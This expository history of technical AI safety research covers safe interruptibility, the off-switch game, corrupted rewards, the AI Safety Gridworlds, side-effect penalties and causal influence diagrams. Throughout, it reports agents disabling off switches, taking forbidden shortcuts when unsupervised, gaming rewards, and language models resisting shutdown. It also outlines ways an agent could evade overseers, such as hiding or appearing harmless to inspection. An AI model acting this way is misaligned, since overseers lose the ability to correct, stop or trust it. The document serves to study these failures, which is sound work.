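Orseau and Armstrong's abstract described an operator pressing "the big red button", and newspapers took up the phrase. Several reported that Google had developed a button to stop dangerous AI. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues called this description misleading in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), because installing a kill switch is not technically difficult. The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems also have little to do with a final shutdown, since they cover brief, repeated interruptions after which the agent goes on learning.

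Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who also co-wrote *Corrigibility*, raised a more serious objection in *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry last edited in February 2017. He argued that the method changes only what happens after a real interruption, so it doesn't help with an AI that wants to bring about some future outcome, realises it must keep running to do so, and acts before anyone has ever stopped it. He added that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it.

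The first point is right about Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa, which don't foresee anything. It is less clearly right about the universal agent, which plans far ahead but always as if its actions will be carried out. The second point applies to all three agents. The theorems assume the override is in place and don't cover agents that could remove it.

An agent that never tries to remove the override may still destroy it by accident, because indifference gives it no reason to be careful. Armstrong acknowledged this about his own method in 2015, writing that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button's mechanism if it needed the raw materials. Safe interruptibility has the same gap. If a random exploratory action breaks the button, the agent can still learn the best uninterrupted policy and satisfy the definition. Armstrong argued that indifference must be combined with more active measures, but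 that an AI with no motive to attack one of its key vulnerabilities is still very valuable. This is reasonable for a robot that can't reach its button, but less reassuring for a system that writes software or builds other agents, as in the construction example.

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all algorithms could easily be made safely interruptible, and gave policy search as an example. Policy search tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, without estimating the value of individual actions. They also noted that some interruptions ought to affect an agent's plans. A robot scheduled to stop for an hour at 2 a.m. every night should finish or secure its work beforehand, for example by taking a pan off the stove. A safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption will come, so preparing for scheduled ones may need a completely different solution.

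The method suits cases where interruptions happen during training but not afterward. Engineers who train a Mars rover on Earth may stop it and carry it back whenever it leaves the test area. Nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover should learn to drive as if it will never be interrupted.

### Several learners at once

El Mhamdi and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, asked what happens when several agents learn together. In their example, two self-driving cars travel along a narrow road, with Adam in the first and Bob in the second. Both cars learn to go fast without getting too close to each other. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars down, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, despite a small penalty. Adam's brakes still work, but he is now too afraid to use them, even when there is snow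 on the road.

Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions of Adam's. The 2016 definition also doesn't work for several agents learning at once, because it compares an agent with the best policy, and each agent's best policy then depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which requires that interruptions leave the agents able to try everything infinitely often. It also requires that, given the current values, state and action, how an agent updates its values does not depend on how often interruptions succeed.

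Agents that observe everyone's actions meet the second condition if they use a rule such as Q-learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents that see only their own actions do not meet it, using a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. Suppose the second agent already prefers 1 and picks at random one time in five. Without interruptions, it plays 0 a tenth of the time, so the first agent is rewarded for one in ten of its 0s. If interruptions succeed 90% of the time, this falls to one in a hundred. The first agent can't see that interruptions caused the drop, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice.

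El Mhamdi and colleagues' solution is to tell every agent when any agent is interrupted, and to have them all ignore that step. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted experience is likely to introduce bias. If interruptions occurred only when a robot arrived in a particular room, deleting those steps would make the room seem unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this because interruptions in their model depend on the situation before an action, not on its result, so the remaining steps still provide unbiased evidence of what each action does. Their proofs cover agents that store values in tables. They expected that a neural network might learn too much from the situations that interruptions repeatedly push it into.

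### A reason to leave the switch on

In *The Off-Switch Game*, another paper from 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley tried to give a machine a positive reason to keep its off switch. They described a robot that isn't sure what its human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

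Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is real and decides accordingly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human will prevent the bad outcome. In general, for an action of unknown worth $U$,

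$$\mathbf{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbf{E}[U],\,0)$$

so a robot that trusts the human's judgement never loses by waiting. This robot wants the switch to work, because the human's decision tells it something, whereas an indifferent agent would not care if the switch broke.

The incentive disappears when the robot becomes certain that its action is good, or when the human is too unreliable. In the example, if the human makes the wrong decision with probability $p$, waiting is worth $6 - 10p$, which is less than 2 once $p$ exceeds 0.4. Soares and colleagues had also warned that uncertainty about goals doesn't protect against a mistake in how the machine learns them. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by showing their dissatisfaction. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists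 attempts to turn it off before it can drug everyone.

### Which algorithms avoid interruption

Langlois and Everitt (2021) answered the open question about policy search in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They replaced the interruption scheme with a single function that takes the agent's policy and the current state and gives the action carried out. This covers human overrides as well as safety filters, faulty motors and errors from compressing a network to fit a small computer.

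Policy search adapts to interruptions because it compares the total rewards that policies actually earn. In the two-state example, always taking $b$ earns 1.8 and always taking $a$ earns at most 1.75, so it would choose $b$. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can work around its overseers. It can steer towards situations where they interfere less, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch in advance. It can also shape the policy itself so that it doesn't trigger the override, for instance by making a network look harmless to someone who inspects it. Policy search has an incentive to do both, Sarsa only the first, and Q-learning neither.

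Their analysis also showed that ignoring interruptions depends on whether the learning rule takes account of what the agent meant to do or what it ended up doing. The 2016 results had commonly been explained by Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa on-policy, and DeepMind's researchers had suggested the same after testing both in a small off-switch environment in 2017. But an on-policy method can also ignore interruptions if it draws the next action from the agent's intended policy, as Safe-Sarsa does.

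Ignoring interference isn't always desirable. An agent that plans as if all its actions go through will not learn to protect its own motors. Langlois and Everitt therefore don't recommend one type of algorithm for every purpose. A designer who wants an agent to respect an override and also avoid damaging itself would need it to ignore the first kind of interference and learn from the second.

Everitt later returned to the wider question of how people can keep control. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally defined the shutdown problem and compared two solutions. The first, shutdown instructability, is a variant of corrigibility that relies on the agent following a person's instruction to shut down. The second, shutdown alignment, requires less human oversight, but they found that it does less to preserve human autonomy.

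Carey and Everitt also described an algorithm that guarantees shutdown instructability under demanding conditions. The agent must understand what shutting down means, which ideally includes handing control back responsibly and not just stopping. It must also understand caution, roughly that shutting down must leave people safe, and vigilance, roughly that people will ask for a shutdown when they need one. Both depend on what people really value. The proof also requires vigilance to hold with certainty, and they expect existing methods to sometimes fall short of that. The 2016 paper left the operator out of its analysis, since its theorems hold whether or not people press the button wisely.

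In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that some language models did not always follow instructions to allow their own shutdown. The 2016 theorems neither predict this behaviour nor rule it out, because they concern what agents with tables of values, or an uncomputable planner, learn from interruptions they have experienced. A language model may resist a shutdown without having experienced one in training, perhaps because training rewarded it for finishing tasks. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually adjust the policy directly towards higher reward, which is closer to policy search than to Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs therefore would not guarantee protection even for a model that people had often interrupted in training.

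## Corrupted rewards and the first safety test environments, 2017–2018

Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption assumed the agent's rewards were correct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter at ANU and Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg at DeepMind, dropped that assumption. They wanted one model for several mistakes that people usually treat separately. For example, an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016 kept circling a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. A house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. A very capable agent might take over the reward channel on purpose.

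Ordinary RL can tolerate random noise in the reward because the noise averages out, but it cannot correct for an error that always occurs in the same place and in the same direction.

### True and observed reward

The model is a Markov decision process with one extra part, a corruption function $C$. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which is what the designers care about. The agent sees only the observed reward

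$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The corruption function $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. Everitt and colleagues call an MDP with such a function a corrupt reward MDP.

They measure performance by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the environment. If $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected total of true reward that policy $\pi$ collects in environment $\mu$ up to time $t$, then

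$$\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'}\dot G_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

If baking cakes is really worth 0.9 per step and showering is worth 0, the robot's regret grows by 0.9 with every step it spends in the shower. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so the paper considers its worst-case regret over a class of environments.

If corruption is unlimited, no agent can reliably do well. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes to match, so the agent sees the same rewards in both. It therefore acts the same way in both, and if it earns a true reward of 0.7 per step in one, it earns 0.3 in the other. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the shower reward or the cake reward is the false one. The best it can do is split its time equally between them and lose half of what is at stake either way. The same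 argument gives the paper's "no free lunch" theorem, that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

Everitt and colleagues then made the task much easier by assuming that the designers know some states to be safe from corruption, and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, for every threshold $x$ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction $1 - x$ of the risky states have a true reward of at least $x$, so at least half have a true reward of at least ½.

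Ordinary RL still fails. Suppose there are five risky states, of which at most two are corrupt.

| State | Observed reward | True reward if no state is corrupt | True reward if A and E are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward settles in A. If A and E are corrupt, it earns 0.2 per step instead of the 1 available in E, so its regret is 0.8 per step. With $n$ risky states, the theorem gives a regret of $1 - 1/n$, or 0.99 for a hundred states.

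An agent that treats the reward only as evidence about the true reward, as Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, is still vulnerable to this, because both columns of true rewards fit everything it could ever observe. It has to rely on its prior beliefs, and for almost any prior there is an environment in the class where the state it prefers is corrupt. Removing an agent's motive to deceive itself is therefore not enough if it can't find out where its sensors are wrong.

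This is a worst-case result, and going to A is a sensible bet if corruption is as rare as the agent believes. But in all the paper's examples, the corrupt states are the ones that give the highest observed reward. An agent that searches for the highest reward will be drawn to states where an error inflates it.

### Checking one state from another

In ordinary RL, an agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no way to check whether the reward is inflated. The first remedy is to give the agent information about states it is not in. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen for the true reward of showering.

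Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If an ordinary agent sees 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$, the true rewards may be 0 and 1, both 0 (if $s_2$ is corrupt), or both 1 (if $s_1$ is corrupt). Suppose instead that the agent receives a report about both states in each state. If both reports give 0 for $s_1$ and 1 for $s_2$, those must be the true rewards, because the same false report could appear in both states only if both were corrupt.

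Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled RL. They prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. With two corrupt states, observing a reward from five states is enough, because at least three of the observations are correct and agree.

Some existing proposals could meet this condition. A person can make occasional careful evaluations while the agent is back in the lab, and a story can describe any situation, wherever the agent is. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, is a borderline case. A person's actions mostly give the agent information about states it could soon reach, so it may get too few independent views of each one.

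The theorem covers errors that depend on where the agent is. If human evaluators are consistently wrong about a state, they will be wrong about it wherever the agent is, and a majority vote will only repeat the mistake. The paper acknowledges that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

### Choosing at random among good states

For an agent that can learn only from its own rewards, the paper adapts quantilisation, an idea Jessica Taylor of MIRI published in 2016. A quantilising agent explores until it has seen every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there.

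Suppose one state in a hundred is corrupt and $\delta$ is 0.9. Since high rewards are common, at least ten states pass the threshold, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent therefore has at least a 90% chance of landing in a state whose true reward is 0.9 or more, which is worth at least 0.81 on average. Its regret is at most 0.19 per step. For $q$ corrupt states out of $|\mathcal S|$, the best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, and the general bound is

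$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\,\text{Reg} \;\le\; 1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06. In the five-state example, where two states may be corrupt, it comes to 0.86, which is no better than the ordinary agent's 0.8. The method helps only if corrupt states are rare compared with good ones.

Occasional random actions do not have the same effect. If dozens of actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state, random actions will nearly always lead to the corrupt one. The quantilising agent chooses a state at random rather than an action, so it has an even chance of reaching the good one.

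In most real tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying put. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general agent for these tasks that chooses between policies that get their rewards from different states. They considered it unsuitable for practical use because it must first estimate the value of every policy. Its guarantee is also often much weaker.

They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four were goal tiles worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

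| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward averaged about 0.92 throughout because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents observed about the same reward but received far more true reward, with large differences between runs depending on which tile they had picked.

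The results for a single goal tile are unexpectedly low, and the paper does not explain why. An even choice between one goal tile and one corrupt tile should yield 0.45 on average. All three thresholds should also give the same result, since each includes the goal and corrupt tiles and excludes the empty ones. The experiment illustrates the idea but does not test the bound, because the theorem assumes that high rewards are common and most of the tiles gave almost no reward.

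### Eight problems on a grid

Later in 2017 the team published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced nine test environments of the same kind, representing eight safety problems. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In most of them the agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 point per step and gets 50 for reaching a goal.

Each environment scores the agent with two functions. The agent sees the reward function $R$ and learns from it, but never sees the performance function $R^*$, which measures what the designers really want, including safety. Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when they are the same but the reward is hard to earn.

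"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two then-recent deep-learning agents. Rainbow is off-policy and extends Q-learning with a neural network and several refinements, while A2C is on-policy and adjusts its policy directly towards higher reward. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

| Problem | What can go wrong | Result |
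|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | The agent presses a button that disables its off switch | A2C pressed it, Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | It pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good | Both did so |
| Absent supervisor | It takes a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | Both did so |
| Reward gaming: boat race | It moves back and forth over one marker instead of racing | Both did so |
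| Reward gaming: tomatoes | It puts a bucket on its head, so that all the plants look watered | Both did so |
| Self-modification | It drinks whisky, which makes most of its later actions random | Rainbow drank it, but not when it used Sarsa's update |
| Distributional shift | It walks into lava because the bridge has moved since training | Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5 |
| Adversaries | An enemy predicts which box it will open and puts the prize in the other | A2C did almost perfectly, Rainbow did badly in the end |
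| Safe exploration | It enters water while still learning the way | Both reached the goal, but entered the water over 100 times |

In the absent-supervisor grid, the visible and hidden scores can differ. The agent loses 30 visible points for crossing a yellow tile on the short path if the supervisor is present, as it is in half of the episodes. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points every time. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, reports that when the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns a visible 47 and a hidden 17. The safe route earns 41 on both, so taking the shortcut raises the visible score by 6 points but lowers the hidden score by 24.

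Leike and colleagues judged agents by a score the agents couldn't see, which may seem unfair. They agreed that the failures were not the agents' fault, since nobody had designed these algorithms with such problems in mind, but argued that real reward functions will also leave things out. They gave specification problems higher research priority than robustness problems because an agent has good reason to become more robust by itself, but no reason to correct a faulty reward.

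The off-switch result agrees with the theory of safe interruptibility. Halfway along its route, the agent enters a cell where an interruption has a 50% chance of holding it until the episode ends. A2C learned to detour to a button that prevents the interruption. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, ignored the button, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem would suggest. Like the theorem, this result required the learning algorithm to record the action the interruption imposed, a move up that left the agent in place, instead of the action the agent had chosen. The researchers made a small change to Rainbow's program to do this, and also switched off one of its usual refinements, which would have made it partly on-policy. Rainbow's result suggests that the theorem's reasoning can extend from tables of values to a neural network, at least a small one.

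The whisky environment reverses the ranking. Drinking is worth 5 points, but afterwards the agent moves at random nine times out of ten and takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow values the state after drinking as if it could still walk straight to the gold, so it drinks. With Sarsa's update, it takes its random moves into account and walks around the flask. Rainbow was safe beside the off switch because it likewise disregarded anything that diverted it from its best policy.

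### Penalties for side effects

The box in the corner became the subject of a separate line of work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to avoid needless damage without a list of everything it must not break. An agent crossing a room should go around a vase even if that takes a little longer, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward instead of forbidding irreversible actions:

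$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $d$ measures how far the actual state is from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance matters. Both the baseline and the measure can go wrong, as later versions of the paper showed with a few more gridworlds.

If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent will try to stop all change, including change caused by others. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another grid, an agent earned 50 points for rescuing a vase from the belt and then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the rescue. The remedy is to compare each state with what would have happened had the agent done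 nothing at only the last step. The agent is then penalized once for each action, at the same time as it receives the reward for that action.

The obvious measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access to all states:

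$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

where $R(x;s)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $s$ and 0 if it can't (a discounted version also counts the number of steps). Suppose the agent could reach all of ten states from the baseline. If pushing the box to the right leaves nine within reach, the penalty is 0.1, and if pushing it into the corner leaves four, the penalty is 0.6. If the safe route costs two extra points in steps, the agent takes it once $\beta$ is above 4. Under the simpler measure both moves cost 1, because even after pushing the box right and back again the agent ends up on the wrong side of it.

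The experiments supported this. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one, the simpler measure scored 0 on the box grid with every baseline, while relative reachability scored close to 1. With the step-by-step baseline, relative reachability also avoided the failures on the sushi and vase grids. But Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each grid using its performance score, which would not be available to someone deploying an agent. They also needed a perfect simulator and had to know the reachability of every state from every other, which is impossible in a large environment. Doing nothing is also not always harmless. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so compared with that baseline, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

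The penalty can also conflict with interruptibility. When the baseline was the agent never having acted, agents penalised only for losses of reachability disabled an off switch. Penalising any change prevented this, but it also discourages useful changes.

Two of the five people behind this work, Orseau and Legg, came from universal artificial intelligence, but the work does not draw on that theory. The agent is a table-based Q-learner in a small Markov decision process. The idea of reachability comes from engineers' and roboticists' work on safe exploration, and the problem of side effects comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016).

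### Two lists of problems

*Concrete Problems* appeared in June 2016, the same month as the paper on safe interruptibility. Three of its six authors were at Google Brain, which was then separate from DeepMind, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper dealt with accidents, in which a system does harm that its designers did not intend, and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess, try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use behavior learned in the office on a factory floor. It also can't ask people about every object it is about to throw away, so it needs a way to act correctly with little supervision, which the paper called scalable oversight.

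| Problem | One of the five in *Concrete Problems* | One of the eight gridworld problems | Earlier work behind the gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Yes | Yes | Amodei and colleagues |
| Reward hacking or gaming | Yes | Yes | Clark and Amodei's boat race; the delusion box |
| Safe exploration | Yes | Yes | Machine learning and control |
| Distributional shift | Yes | Yes | Machine learning |
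| Scalable oversight | Yes | No | – |
| Safe interruptibility | No | Yes | Orseau and Armstrong |
| Self-modification | No | Yes | Orseau and Ring, Hibbard, Hutter's group |
| Absent supervisor | No | Yes | Armstrong, Bostrom, MIRI |
| Adversaries | No | Yes | Bandit theory and machine learning |

Four of the five problems on the Google Brain list are also among DeepMind's eight. This overlap is not strong evidence that the researchers' different training hardly mattered, because the lists were not independent. DeepMind's came 17 months later and credits the earlier one for the problem of side effects. Ideas also travelled in the other direction, since Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading and mentioned shutdown as an interesting problem in its own right.

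The additions are more informative. Two of them, interruptibility and self-modification, came from the universal-AI circle, as did the delusion box, which became the bucket in the tomato garden. The team developed the third, the absent-supervisor grid, with people at MIRI, and Pedro Ortega had already published on the fourth, bandit problems with friendly and hostile opponents. Several members seem to have added their earlier work to a shared core, so universal artificial intelligence accounts for about a quarter of the list.

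The omission of scalable oversight is poor evidence of a difference in interests. Leike and colleagues left it out because they found it hard to turn into a gridworld, and Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic were working on it with OpenAI the same year.

The two groups did differ in their reasons for studying these problems. Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios about superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and preferred to start from practical faults in modern machine learning. Leike and colleagues chose their problems with the safety of very powerful agents in mind, and said some might matter less until such agents exist. The groups' methods also differed. On reward hacking, which both groups had chosen, Everitt and Hutter's circle contributed a formal definition, an impossibility theorem and bounds on regret, and ran the experiments in AIXIjs, the demonstration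 software for universal agents. Researchers' backgrounds seem to have influenced how they studied a problem more than whether they chose it.

### What a toy grid can show

One criticism of the gridworlds is that their main results were nearly certain in advance. If a shortcut raises the reward but lowers the hidden score, any agent that learns to maximise reward will do badly on the hidden score. This criticism doesn't apply to the off-switch and whisky grids, where the outcome depended on the learning rule. It applies only partly to the boat race, where cheating earns no more reward than racing and the agents could have learned either.

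Passing such a test is even weaker evidence than failing it. *Parenting* (2019) used human guidance to train an agent in a version of the absent-supervisor grid with the supervisor present, and then removed the supervisor. The agent kept to its safe route in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four. But almost nothing else in the small grid changed when the supervisor left, and the training method gave no signal that unsupervised behaviour went unpunished. A capable system deployed in a company would have many more clues about whether it was supervised, and much more to gain from misbehaving when it wasn't.

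Leike and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They called the grids minimal safety checks, reasoning that an algorithm that fails in them is unlikely to be safe in harder environments. They warned that a test suite can reveal problems but cannot prove there are none, and that tuning an agent to the hidden scores would not count as progress. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) similarly criticized the *Concrete Problems* agenda, matching three of its five problems to real-world cases and looking for what such frameworks leave out.

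In December 2019 Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the grids were useful for showcasing problems, but that he wanted proper benchmarks because a good one gives researchers something to compete on. He pointed to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that had driven progress in computer vision. He thought benchmarks for safe exploration, adversarial inputs and distributional shift were already feasible, and OpenAI had just released one for safe exploration. Benchmarks for off switches and for agents that alter their own rewards were harder to build, because they need environments complex enough to contain a realistic way of cheating, and the agents of 2019 could hardly learn to act in such environments.

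Researchers now often discover reward hacking in leading language models, either by accident or through deliberate probing. Because these models are expensive and closed to outsiders, controlled experiments on them are difficult, so researchers have begun using the old grids again. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted all nine grids to text and gave them to four models without stating the aim or the rewards. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* uses five of the grids to study whether an agent can work out safety rules from experience when its instructions never mention safety.

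Some of the scores are easy to misread. On the absent-supervisor grid, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the visible reward and 13 on the hidden score. A model that always takes the shortcut would average 32 and 17, so GPT-5-mini seems to have ignored the supervisor rather than exploited its absence. Çağatan and Zhao report that all four models ignored the supervisor. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells but earned only 9 points of visible reward. A reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 completed laps and earned 24, so GPT-5-mini's loop was as much a failure to earn reward as a way of gaming it. The same Qwen model did very well on the off-switch grid because it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect. It walked into the cell and, when it could no longer move, concluded that it had picked up the object.

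Training produced clearer cases of gaming. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning on the visible reward. Before training, these models had shown no such gap between the visible and hidden scores. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score close to 0. On the absent-supervisor grid, the largest model reached about 40 points of visible reward and a hidden score of about 25, compared with 44 and 29 for a policy that takes the shortcut only when unwatched.

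The models found the rewarding loop so quickly that they never tried a full lap and had nothing better to learn from. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and giving credit for individual steps did not help on the two grids tested. The researchers have not yet shown that the same behavior occurs in agents that use tools or write code.

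## Agent incentives and causal influence diagrams, from 2019

The delusion box, the off switch and the corrupt reward channel each had its own mathematical model. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) looked for one method that would work for all such problems. They asked whether one can tell what an agent would benefit from knowing or controlling just from the structure of its training set-up, meaning what the agent sees, what it affects and what it gets rewarded for. If so, designers could find a bad incentive without first working out the agent's policy.

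### Drawing the set-up

In a causal graph, each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions, some represent its utility, and the rest are chance nodes. The agent makes its decisions to maximise the expected sum of the utility nodes. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

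*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit each user's interests. They don't want it to show polarising posts that change the user's opinions and so make clicks easier to get.

| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Chance | – |
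| Model of opinions | Chance | Original opinions |
| Posts | Decision | Model of opinions |
| Influenced opinions | Chance | Original opinions, posts |
| Clicks | Utility | Posts, influenced opinions |

The diagram contains no numbers, so a full model also needs a probability distribution for every node except the decision, where the agent chooses the policy. Suppose users start out moderate and click on 30% of neutral posts and 20% of divisive ones, but divisive posts make them angry, and angry users click on 50% of divisive posts. The best policy is then to show divisive posts. For a real recommender, nobody knows these numbers, but the arrows are often easy to guess.

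### Four kinds of incentive

The 2019 paper defined two kinds of incentive, to observe a variable and to intervene on it. The 2021 paper used the older names for these, value of information and value of control, and added response incentives and instrumental control incentives. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) had already compared versions of the new concepts with the 2019 ones.

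A variable has **value of information** if the agent could get more reward by observing it before deciding. In a simple example where opinions don't change, half the users like gardening and half like football. A post on the right subject gets a click 30% of the time, and a post on the wrong one 10%. A recommender with no information about the user gets clicks on 20% of its posts. If it has a model that identifies the right subject four times out of five, it gets 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. Observing the user's opinions directly would raise this to 30%, so both the model and the original opinions have value of information.

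To check whether a variable can have value of information, one draws an arrow from it to the decision, if there isn't one already. The variable can have value of information only if it could still provide information about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent knows. A rule called d-separation determines whether it could. Information can pass along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless a variable on the way is already known. Where two arrows point into the same variable, the rule is reversed. For example, a burglar and an earthquake can both set off an alarm. News of an earthquake is no evidence about burglars unless one knows that the alarm rang, in which case it makes a burglar less likely.

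In the recommender example, information can pass from the original opinions through the influenced opinions to the clicks, since the recommender knows neither the influenced opinions nor the clicks when it decides. If the recommender were also given a summary computed from the model of opinions, which isn't part of the original example, the summary would be useless, because its only connection to the clicks runs through the model, which the recommender already knows. The influenced opinions come after the decision, so the question of knowing them beforehand doesn't arise.

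A variable has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, make a different decision if the variable changed. The test is to delete the arrows from useless observations to the decision, then look for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision. The original opinions still have a path, which runs through the model, but the summary does not.

Designers may want such an incentive or want to avoid it. An agent should respond to its shutdown button, but a university's system for predicting applicants' grades should not respond to race. In the 2021 paper's example, an applicant's race affects which high school they attended, the school affects their education, and the system takes the school as an input. Race then has a response incentive but no value of information, because it would not improve predictions that already use the school. If the designers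 remove the school from the inputs, the response incentive disappears and race gains value of information, meaning that the system would use race if it had access to it.

A variable has **value of control** if the agent could get more utility by choosing how that variable behaves. The test is whether a path of arrows, which may pass through the decision, leads from the variable to the utility after the same deletion. For instance, a better model of opinions would improve the choice of posts and so get more clicks. But the original opinions also pass the test, although the recommender can't change what users thought before they used it. The 2019 paper had pointed out this oddity, comparing it to people wishing that gravity were weaker.

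An **instrumental control incentive** also requires that the agent can influence the variable. The test is a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. Formally, the incentive exists in a situation where the agent knows $\mathbf{pa}^D$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbf{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]\;\ne\;\mathbf{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]$$

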